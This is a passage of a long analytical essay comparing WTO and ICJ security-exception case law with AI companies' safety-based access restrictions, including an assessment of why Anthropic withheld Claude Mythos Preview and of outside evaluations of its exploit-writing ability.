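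An advantage of the test is that the panel could reach this result without deciding whether Qatar was right about Saudi Arabia's motive. But Saudi Arabia lost on its refusal to prosecute only because nothing connected that refusal to the stated danger. If a prosecution had depended on testimony from beIN's staff, the refusal might well have passed the test.

### The American defeats of 2022

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium after finding that imports threatened its national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained to the WTO. The United States argued that the world's over-supply of steel amounted to an emergency in international relations, as Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. In four reports published on 9 December 2022, the panels ruled that one of the circumstances listed in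 the security clause must actually exist, and they found no such emergency. Third World Network reported that they recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with GATT.

Later that month another panel ruled on an American order that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had defended the order by citing China's suppression of freedoms in Hong Kong. The panel took that concern seriously but held that an "emergency" must be close to a breakdown in relations between states. It found no such emergency, partly because the two sides were still trading and cooperating in other fields.

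The United States lost all five cases because its situation did not meet any of the listed circumstances, so the panels did not reach the question of plausibility. This was hard to foresee. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, written when the Russian ruling came out in 2019, predicted that the United States could show an emergency fairly easily, given its military operations abroad, but would have more trouble connecting the tariffs to it. In these cases, a short list of dangers that outsiders could verify constrained the United States far more than the duty of good faith did.

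### The case for letting the invoker decide

The United States maintains that Article XXI is wholly self-judging, and its argument is stronger than critics sometimes allow. USTR argues from the text, under which "nothing" in the treaty prevents a member from taking "any action" that it "considers necessary", so the relevant judgement is the member's own. The drafters made Article XX, the general exception for aims such as protecting health, open to outside review by writing "necessary" without "which it considers" and adding a condition against discrimination. The WTO's dispute rules also allow certain complaints to proceed only where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that the conditions hold, whereas Article XXI does not mention a determination by anyone other than the member.

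The drafting history also gives USTR some support. The first American draft, in 1946, did not contain the word "considers". The Americans added it in 1947, and only to the security exception. USTR and Russia have also argued on practical grounds that trade panels have no expertise in military threats and may endanger the trading system by ruling on them.

The most attractive part of the American case is USTR's view that a country harmed by a security measure can still bring a non-violation complaint, which asks a panel to assess the benefits the country has lost even though nobody has broken a rule. Australia dropped its reservation about the clause in 1947 after being assured of this. As with Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause, the invoker would give something up, and no judge would have to decide whether it was sincere.

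The argument from the clause's wording supports letting the member that invokes it decide what is necessary, and the panel in the Russian case allowed this. The argument does much less to explain why the clause lists three circumstances. USTR says they "guide" a member's judgement, but a guide that nobody may enforce adds little to the words "which it considers necessary". Drafters who want no limits can leave the list out, as the United States, Mexico and Canada did in the trade agreement they signed in 2018.

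The Russian panel also read the history differently. Some of the Americans preparing the 1947 text feared that a fully self-judging exception would let members use security as a mere pretext for "a legal escape from compliance". Their side won a vote, and the draft that followed left members free to judge necessity but not the other elements. The panel found no common understanding in members' later practice, and *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) likewise argues that practice does not support an entirely self-judging reading. A member invoking the exception has an obvious interest in claiming to be the sole judge, so its claim is weak evidence.

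The point about expertise is strong when judging whether a tariff or a blockade is necessary, but weak when judging whether a war is going on. A non-violation complaint is valuable, but it compensates the victim without exposing a false claim, an outcome that a government with a large economy may gladly accept.

### Two cases at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled on security clauses both with and without the word "considers". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it examined the US embargo that the GATT panel could not review. The two countries' 1956 friendship treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Because the treaty, unlike GATT, did not include the word "considers", the judges held that they could decide whether the embargo was necessary. They rejected the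 American defence. The United States had been criticising Nicaragua's policies for four years, and the judges saw no evidence that those policies had become a threat to US essential security in May 1985, when the embargo began.

*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a looser clause. Djibouti had asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. Their legal assistance treaty let either country refuse a request if it "considers" that complying would harm its security or other essential interests. The court held that a country must use even this discretion in good faith, and accepted that France's reason, that the file contained intelligence material, fell within the clause. But France still broke the treaty, because a separate article required it to give reasons for refusing and it gave Djibouti none.

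Together, the two judgments suggest that the word "considers" greatly weakens review but does not eliminate it. The French case also shows that a separate duty to give reasons is useful, because a court can enforce that duty even when it has almost no power over the decision itself.

### Rulings without effect

A panel report binds the parties only after the WTO's members adopt it, and an appeal prevents adoption until the Appellate Body has ruled. The United States has for years blocked the appointment of judges to that body, which now has none and has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore keep the panel report from becoming binding by appealing.

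The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong reports. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explained that the appeals put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely and spared the United States from changing its tariffs. USTR (2022) had already rejected the steel reports and repeated its position that the WTO could not review national security issues. Saudi Arabia also appealed, then made peace with Qatar, which dropped its case in April 2022. Of the seven reports described here, only the one in the Russian case took formal effect, and Russia, which had invoked the exception, had won that case.

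China had retaliated against the steel tariffs with its own duties. A WTO panel ruled on those duties in 2023, and CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* calls the result the first American win in the series. So countries that thought the American security claim was false could neither enforce a ruling against it nor rely on the WTO to approve their retaliation.

The United States has not softened its position. When Brazil challenged new American tariffs in August 2025, the United States agreed to talks but maintained that national security matters were not open to WTO review. That December, it restated its reading of Article XXI in a paper on WTO reform, ahead of a ministerial conference in March 2026.

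### The plausibility test and the example clause

The invented clause lets a company restrict access "where it considers a restriction necessary for safety or security". If a panel with the same powers as the one in the Russian case reviewed Alder's suspension of Birch under this clause, Alder would have less to prove than a government does under the trade clause. The United States lost because its situation fit none of the circumstances listed in the trade clause. The invented clause has no such list, so Alder wouldn't have to show that any particular kind of danger existed. The timing of the suspension wouldn't matter either, because the clause doesn't require an emergency.

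Alder would have to state an interest, and "preventing the use of our model to write malicious code" is more precise than anything Russia offered. Suspending an account that has sent forty requests for such code is a plausible way to protect that interest, so the review would end there.

Alder would probably still win if a simple filter could have blocked the requests, or if the suspension were permanent. It might even win if a customer with no competing product had sent sixty such requests and received only a warning. A bold reviewer could treat that lighter treatment as a sign of bad faith, but the panel in the Russian case upheld a ban that distinguished between fast and slow trains.

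A restriction with no connection to the stated danger would fail the test. For example, Alder might cite the malicious requests but leave Birch's access unchanged and only forbid Birch to name Alder's model in its advertising. That restriction would fail because it would not stop anyone from writing malware.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a restriction is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 per cent of genuine restrictions and 90 per cent of pretextual ones would pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the probability that Alder's reason is genuine from 50 per cent to about 52. A failure is strong evidence of a pretext, lowering the probability to about 9 per cent, but a company can usually avoid failing by choosing a danger that fits the restriction it already wants.

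## Necessity and equal treatment of equal dangers

When a government invokes Article XX, GATT's general exception, a panel, not the government, decides what is necessary. The article covers measures that protect human, animal or plant health, enforce ordinary laws, conserve natural resources or serve several other aims.

The WTO Appellate Body explained in *Korea – Beef* (2000) that a government relying on Article XX must pass two tests. First, it must show that its measure serves one of the listed aims and, for health and law enforcement, that the measure is necessary. Second, it must satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, which governs how it applies the measure. The government may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", and the measure may not be a "disguised restriction on international trade".

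### How the necessity test works

The *Korea – Beef* dispute grew out of fraud by butchers. Around 1990, many of them were selling foreign beef as Korean beef, which was more expensive. Korea responded by making small shops choose between selling only domestic beef and selling only imported beef. By 1998, about 45,000 shops sold Korean beef and about 5,000 sold foreign beef. Korea argued that the separate shops were necessary to enforce its law against deceptive practices.

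"Necessary" can mean anything from indispensable to merely helpful. The WTO Appellate Body placed it much closer to indispensable, and named three main factors to weigh:

- The importance of the aim. The more vital it is, the more readily a panel should accept the measure.
- The measure's contribution to that aim.
- The measure's effect on trade. A mild restriction is easier to justify than a severe one.

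A measure that does well on all three still fails if the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive one. Korea lost on this point because it already used milder methods against the same kind of fraud. Traders sold meat from dairy cattle as Hanwoo, the native Korean breed, and foreign pork and seafood as Korean. Restaurants, which sold about 45 per cent of the imported beef, misdescribed it too. In all these cases Korea relied on inspections, record-keeping and fines.

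Korea objected that Article XX does not require a government to be consistent. The judges replied that they were using the comparison only as evidence that ordinary policing, if it is enough for pork, may well be enough for beef.

Korea also said that it wanted to eliminate fraud, which policing could not do. The judges agreed that a country may choose its own level of enforcement, but doubted that Korea had chosen to eliminate fraud, since that would probably have meant banning foreign beef altogether. They also noted that better policing would have cost the Korean treasury money, whereas the separate shops shifted nearly all the cost to imported beef and its sellers.

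Regan (2007) argues that the talk of weighing is misleading. In the cases he examined, the judges recited the balancing test but also let each country choose its own level of protection, and he thinks the two are logically incompatible. On his reading, the country's right to choose decided every case. A panel asks only whether a milder measure would protect people just as well, not whether the protection justifies the burden it imposes. *Korea – Beef* fits this description fairly well, since Korea lost on the ground that policing could have achieved the same result.

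### A necessary ban that Brazil applied unevenly

A retreaded tyre is a worn tyre casing with a new tread. It has a shorter life than a new tyre, and heaps of discarded tyres catch fire and harbour the mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres to have fewer tyres to dispose of. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, challenged the ban.

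In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the WTO Appellate Body held that a measure as restrictive as an import ban must make a "material" contribution to its aim, but Brazil did not have to quantify that contribution. The panel had reasoned that drivers would replace the imports either with new tyres, which last longer, or with retreads made from casings already in Brazil, which would otherwise become waste. It checked each step against the evidence. The Appellate Body accepted this reasoning, although it thought estimates would have strengthened the case.

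The judges also divided the burden of proof on alternatives. The complaining country has to name them, and the government defending its measure can then answer that an alternative would not give the protection it has chosen, or is too costly or technically difficult to be reasonably available. The Europeans proposed landfill, stockpiling, incineration and recycling. The first three carried health risks of their own, and recycling was too expensive to absorb enough tyres. The Europeans also suggested that Brazil enforce its existing waste rules better, but the judges saw this as an addition to the ban rather than a replacement for it. They concluded that the ban was necessary.

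Brazil lost anyway, because it let in some of the same kinds of tyres. It had exempted certain retreads imported from MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case before the bloc's tribunal. Brazilian retreading companies had also won court injunctions allowing them to import used casings. They could therefore import used European casings and retread them, while European companies could not sell Brazil casings they had already retreaded.

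The panel had excused the MERCOSUR exemption because few tyres were arriving under it. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. However slightly an exemption undermines a ban, the government's reason for treating equal dangers differently has to relate to the ban's aim. The reason here was compliance with a trade tribunal's ruling, which was unrelated to controlling mosquitoes.

This was hard on Brazil, which had to obey the tribunal. But Brazil could have defended the ban there on health grounds and chose not to. The Europeans did not dispute on appeal that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health and the environment. A government with a sincere aim and a necessary measure can therefore still lose because the measure exempts some sources of the danger.

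### Inferring a disguised restriction from inconsistency

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) applies similar ideas to food safety and to animal and plant diseases. Each country chooses how much protection it wants but must base its measures on a risk assessment. It must also avoid arbitrary differences in protection between comparable situations if those differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

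Canada used this last rule in *Australia – Salmon* (1998). Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep out fish diseases, but admitted frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish. The WTO Appellate Body rejected Australia's argument that these cases were not comparable, holding that one disease in common was enough. The panel had also found that the bait and ornamental fish could be presumed at least as risky as the salmon.

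Three "warning signals" suggested that the salmon ban was a disguised restriction on trade:

- Australia had no good reason for the difference in protection.
- The difference was large, since Australia banned one product and tolerated the others.
- Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

Two further facts counted against Australia. A draft official report in 1995 had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban and did not explain the change. Australia also seemed less strict about moving salmon within the country, although the judges gave this little weight.

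The panel had counted discrimination between salmon and the other fish as another factor, but the judges struck it out because it repeated the first warning signal.

The panel suspected that the Australian salmon industry had lobbied for the change in the report. It did not have to prove this, because the warning signals and other facts were enough together, even if no single one would necessarily have been enough.

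Inconsistency can also have an innocent explanation. In the dispute over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding of discrimination or disguised restriction on trade. It noted that people were genuinely anxious about the hormones and that Europe needed uniform rules for its internal beef market. The ban still broke the SPS Agreement because Europe had not based it on a risk assessment.

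*Australia – Salmon* is also a good reason to make anyone invoking a safety exception state how much risk they will accept. Australia described its policy as "very conservative" but not zero-risk, yet its ban on salmon was aimed at zero risk. The WTO Appellate Body insisted on separating the chosen level of protection from the measure meant to achieve it. Once a government has stated the level, outsiders can compare it with what the government does elsewhere.

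### Acting before the evidence is complete

A government sometimes has to act before scientists understand a danger. The SPS Agreement allows provisional measures for this purpose. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body identified four conditions and held that a government must meet all of them:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the information available.
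3. It seeks the further information it needs to assess the risk more objectively.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan wanted exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of a fruit, even if a treatment had already worked on another variety. The information it had gathered did not address whether variety made any difference to the treatment, so the judges held that Japan had not met the third condition. They also found that Japan had taken too long to review the requirement, partly because the missing evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. A government would have more time for its review if the evidence were harder to collect.

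The third condition requires a government to look for evidence, but the government need not find any. The first condition is stricter than it may seem. In a later case about apples, the Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, so a government cannot call its measure provisional merely because an adequate assessment found little danger.

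A government with an otherwise sound policy can still breach a duty to keep its evidence current. The EU limits the use of palm-oil biofuel because growing crops for fuel can push food farming into forests. In its 2024 conclusions on Malaysia's complaint, published by the WTO, a panel held that Malaysia had not shown the limits to be more restrictive than necessary. But it faulted the EU for not reviewing in time the data it used to decide which fuels were high-risk. The European Commission's *WTO rules on renewable energy dispute* (2024) presents the ruling as confirming the EU's overall framework, which is fair, although Malaysia won on how the EU had run it. Argus Media reported that Indonesia later obtained a similar ruling.

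### The case for using these tests on AI

These tests are attractive mainly because nobody has to prove a motive. The panel in *Korea – Beef* accepted that Korea had set up the separate shops at least partly to prevent fraud, but Korea still lost. An AI company's customer could argue similarly by pointing to how the company treats other customers.

The tests also leave considerable room for caution. If Regan is right, a reviewer can ask only whether a milder restriction would satisfy a company's worry about bioweapons, and whether the company worries equally about everyone who poses the same danger. The reviewer cannot tell the company that it worries too much.

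The Korean judges' point about costs also applies here. Closing an account is usually cheaper for an AI company than monitoring it. A company that closes accounts when monitoring would have worked is shifting the burden of its safety policy onto its customers.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that AI moves too fast. Canada asked for talks about salmon in October 1995, and the WTO adopted the rulings in November 1998, according to the Australian foreign ministry's timeline (DFAT, *Australia*). Several generations of frontier models can appear in three years, so a ruling might concern a model that nobody uses any more. A faster reviewer would help, and so would treating early restrictions as provisional. But some of the evidence may never arrive, because nobody should run the most direct test of whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

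A second difficulty is that there are few comparable cases. Australia's rules covered many kinds of fish, some with diseases in common, whereas there are few frontier models and they differ in many ways. The shortage matters most when a company withholds a model from everybody, because no customer has received better treatment. It matters much less when the company serves some customers and refuses others, since there may be thousands of customers to compare.

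The objection that should worry a reviewer most is that a restriction can reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe without any benefit showing in the record. Suppose a model has a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, and a restriction halves this chance. The restriction then saves an average of 100 lives a year. But even without it, the chance of five years passing with no disaster is 99.9 per cent. A reviewer who looked at the record after five years would see customer complaints and no visible benefit.

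Where no statistics exist, the reviewer should follow *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* and accept a chain of reasoning, tested step by step. The reviewer should also let the company decide how much risk is tolerable, as Regan thinks trade judges do. A reviewer who instead weighed a restriction's benefits against its costs would probably undervalue protection against disasters that have never happened.

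There is some evidence that the necessity test is demanding even for ordinary dangers. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counted how often governments failed to justify their measures under the WTO's general exceptions. They failed 61 per cent of the time when a measure had to be necessary, and 37.5 per cent when it only had to "relate to" its aim. These figures suggest that a company would often lose under a necessity test, though they don't prove that the test is too strict, because other countries are more likely to challenge a measure that looks weak.

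One drawback of equal treatment is that an invoker can achieve it by protecting people less. The Europeans argued that Brazil could have obeyed the MERCOSUR tribunal by lifting its tyre ban for every country. That would have ended the discrimination but brought in more tyres. An AI company that loses a case about unequal access might likewise comply by giving a dangerous capability to everyone.

These objections are strong against letting a reviewer weigh the value of safety, but much weaker against asking a company to explain why it treats two similar customers differently. The company can explain this without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is.

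### Barring small rivals and sparing large partners

Suppose Alder's newest model can find security holes in software and write programs that exploit them. Alder cites the example clause and switches this capability off for Birch and eleven other small companies that sell competing coding assistants, but leaves it on for three large partners, including Cedar, which resells access to the model. Alder would probably win under the plausibility test, since the danger is real and fewer users means fewer chances of misuse.

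The necessity test is harder for Alder to pass. Preventing cyberattacks is an important aim, so the first factor favours Alder, but the restriction's contribution to that aim is more doubtful. Suppose the model receives 1,000 malicious requests a month, 100 through the twelve small companies and 900 through the partners. The restriction stops at most a tenth of these requests, and fewer if criminals move to Cedar. A tenth might still count as material, but the small companies have lost the capability completely, so a reviewer should want good evidence of the benefit.

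Birch would then propose alternatives, such as checking users' identities, logging requests and filtering out the worst ones. Alder could reply that these would leave more risk than it will accept. But if Alder relies on the same safeguards at Cedar, it has already accepted that risk, and its reply fails for much the same reason as Korea's did. Alder would have a better answer if Birch had refused to let anyone check its users' identities.

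Under the chapeau, the result depends on why Alder spared its partners:

| Alder's reason for sparing its partners | Does it relate to the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They passed a security audit open to every customer | Yes | Alder passes |
| They passed an audit that Alder offers only to partners | Partly | Alder probably fails |
| Their contracts guarantee them every feature | No | Alder fails |
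| They bring in most of Alder's revenue | No | Alder fails |

The contracts fail for the same reason as the MERCOSUR exemption. They may oblige Alder to serve Cedar, but they do not make Cedar's users less dangerous. Because the audit is open only to partners, Birch may have safeguards as good as Cedar's and no way to prove it. This resembles an American rule on shrimp that the WTO Appellate Body cited in the Brazilian case. The United States restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, but in some circumstances it excluded even shrimp that foreign crews had caught by the same methods American crews used.

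The warning signals from *Australia – Salmon* could then suggest that Alder is protecting its sales. Alder bars one group completely and leaves the other unrestricted. Suppose it also never assessed the small companies' security, and someone removed, without explanation, a recommendation in the safety team's draft to give access to anyone who passed an audit. A reviewer who found all this would have good reason to call the restriction disguised protection, even without a message from the head of sales. The case would be stronger if Alder's own coding assistant still used the capability.

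Alder might answer that it discovered the capability only last week and had no time for audits. The rules for provisional measures could excuse its thin evidence about the danger, but not its decision to cut off only the small companies, because it was just as uncertain about Cedar's users. Alder would also have to start testing the small companies' safeguards and set an early date for a review. If six months passed without a single test, Alder would fail to meet these requirements, as Japan did.

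Alder could end the unequal treatment by opening the audit to Birch or by switching off the capability for Cedar too, but the example clause doesn't require it to do either.

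## Holding back a model on safety grounds

A developer that withholds a new model from nearly everyone usually breaks no promise, since it is rarely obliged to release one. But the reason it gives can be a pretext.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some researchers approved of the caution, while others called it a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages, and in November it published the full model. By then the feared harms had not appeared and other developers had built alternatives. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

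None of this shows that OpenAI's safety reason was a pretext. If its staff believed the model was dangerous, they were mistaken, but they could have foreseen the publicity without being motivated by it. The full release in November is only slight evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had little left to protect by then.

### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it wanted defenders to repair critical software before attackers had anything similar. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build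 or maintain critical software.

Anthropic offered these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic said it would release models of this class to the public once it had made progress on safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", but it did not say how good the safeguards had to be.

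The restriction loosened quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, and gave vetted partners a less restricted model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 blocks requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and usually passes them to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Later in June, an export directive from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both new models. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

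### Three explanations and what they predict

Danger is the explanation Anthropic gave. A second is that it lacked the computing capacity to serve a large new model to everyone. A third is that it wanted to keep competitors from training on the model's outputs and to sell access to large companies at a high price. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Danger | Shortage of capacity | Copying and a premium market |
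|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Organisations that maintain critical software | As many customers as the chips can serve | Large companies that pay well and will not train competing models |
| What stays blocked | Hacking, for most users | Heavy use of any kind | Outputs useful for training a competing model |
| When the restriction ends | When safeguards work or defenders have caught up | When more chips arrive | When competitors have something as good |
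| Price on wider release | No clear prediction | Falls as capacity grows | Stays high |

All three explanations could be true at once, in which case Anthropic had mixed motives. The danger explanation holds only if the model was much better at hacking than the models already on sale, which outsiders can partly check.

### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

Much of the public argument about Mythos Preview confused the skill of finding a software flaw with the separate skill of writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

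Anthropic's own tests showed the largest gain in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in part of the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

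In another test, they ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

The obvious weakness of these results is that Anthropic designed the tests and had an interest in the outcome. It also could not publish most of the flaws, because software maintainers had so far repaired less than 1 per cent of them. The researchers instead published cryptographic hashes of some of their findings, which are short fingerprints that anyone can later use to confirm that the documents have not changed. They also hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model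 in 89 per cent of cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

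These results support Anthropic's account of the danger, and AISI had no model to sell. The dispute is mostly about how much of this ability was new.

#### AISLE's test of cheaper models

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD, and gave it to eight small or cheap models with some background about what the code did. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

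The results were different for a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One of eight models worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and the rest did worse. Fort cautioned that the experiments did not show cheap models finding and exploiting such flaws unaided. The models inspected only code that someone had already picked out, and they described possible exploits without building any.

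Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test in reply to a critic. He gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They found the flaw every time, but they reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right about both versions every time.

False alarms on that scale would make a scanner almost useless by itself. If one function in a thousand has a flaw, a model that always detects it but also flags two-thirds of sound functions would raise about 667 alarms per thousand functions, only one of them correct. The real false-alarm rate may well be lower, since Fort used only one repaired function and his prompts may have encouraged the models to report flaws. He concluded that the surrounding system has to filter out the errors, and his company sells such a system.

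#### Semgrep's trials with the whole file

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave models the entire file instead. In its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each made eight attempts at the FreeBSD file and eight at the OpenBSD one. No model fully identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the problem in two attempts.

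The models did much better when given only the relevant function to read. All three flagship models from American developers recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, although Semgrep's summary is more pessimistic than the results in its tables. AISLE was therefore right that cheaper models can recognise this flaw when shown the relevant code, but choosing where to look is a large part of the work, as Semgrep said.

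Neither company ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Eight attempts is also a small number, since a model with a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times across OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. Semgrep's trials show that the older models were unreliable, but a well-funded attacker might still have succeeded with them.

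#### What an outside review concluded

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models had nearly reached the maximum score.

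Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for a lot of extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had done better than earlier tools.

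AISLE's result weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could find these flaws, but hardly affects the claim about exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit-writing had been one of Anthropic's primary motives for the limited release. Their statement looks more like added detail than a new explanation prompted by AISLE's criticism, because the April announcement had already cited both finding flaws and writing exploits, and Carlini and colleagues had reported the Firefox result the same day.

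Waiting also had a plausible benefit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Defenders therefore had perhaps half a year before attackers could run a similar model without safeguards. The estimate is based on how long open-weight models took to match closed models released before Mythos Preview, so matching a jump as large as this one could take longer.

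According to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, and repairing them had become slower than finding them.

### Was capacity or commerce the real reason?

Even when a model is dangerous, its developer may have held it back for another reason. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. In Bloomberg's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei denied that the company had bought too little "by any reasonable standard". But he said it had planned for tenfold growth in a year, and revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would mean roughly eightyfold growth over a year. He thought a company with enough demand could get more capacity within "a month or two". His denial was about Anthropic's purchases in general and did not address why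 it withheld Mythos Preview.

The public's wait for Fable 5 was also two months, so the timing fits the capacity explanation quite well. Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying a Wall Street Journal report at third hand, reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos partly because extra demand might interfere with the government's own use.

The timing fits the other explanations too. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and a popular new product would help a company attract investors.

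Prices are a better clue. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview. A company trying to preserve a premium market would probably have kept the price up. Mythos 5, still available only to vetted partners, cost the same as the publicly available Fable 5, so Anthropic was not charging extra for exclusive access. The lower price does fit a shortage that had eased, but a model that was cheaper to run would explain it equally well.

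Limited capacity explains Anthropic's next decision less well. In June it had enough chips to offer Fable 5 to everybody, yet it kept Mythos 5 restricted. The two models had the same price and belonged to the same class, but Fable 5 was set apart by its safeguards. This is the best public evidence that danger mattered to the decision. However, it only applies to June, and a chip shortage alone could still explain the decision in April.

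The wish to prevent copying explains less of the April restriction. Google was a launch partner, even though Amodei described it as a competitor in the same interview. The restriction may still have made copying harder, because partners had access for defensive work and a small group is easier to monitor than the public. But that protection shrank once anyone could buy Fable 5's outputs. A separate restriction on AI developers in Fable 5 fits this explanation better than anything in the April release does.

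A company that cites safety is more believable when it gives something up, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. That figure may overstate the sacrifice, because it is a maximum and values the credits at Anthropic's own prices. The real cost was the computing power that partners used, plus whatever Anthropic could have earned by selling it to someone else. According to the summary published with Amodei's interview, he said that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially. He may be right, but outsiders would need sales figures to know by how much.

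Some people thought the release of Fable 5 exposed the April warning as marketing. They asked, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* puts it, why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous. If the danger is real, the release can still be explained, because Fable 5 blocks most of the dangerous requests. Stratechery finds Anthropic's actions understandable and attributes the cynicism to how the company justifies them. The publicity was certainly valuable. In a comment quoted by The Decoder, the programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was warranted this time.

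Anthropic would probably have restricted the model in April even with plenty of chips. The gain in exploit-writing was large, AISI's tests supported the broader claim, and the company kept restricting the version without full safeguards after capacity was no longer an obstacle. The last reason is the weakest because it uses what happened in June to explain a decision made in April.

### Astra, a delay with a published threshold

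OpenAI could cite a written standard when it slowed the release of Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates a model's hacking ability Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

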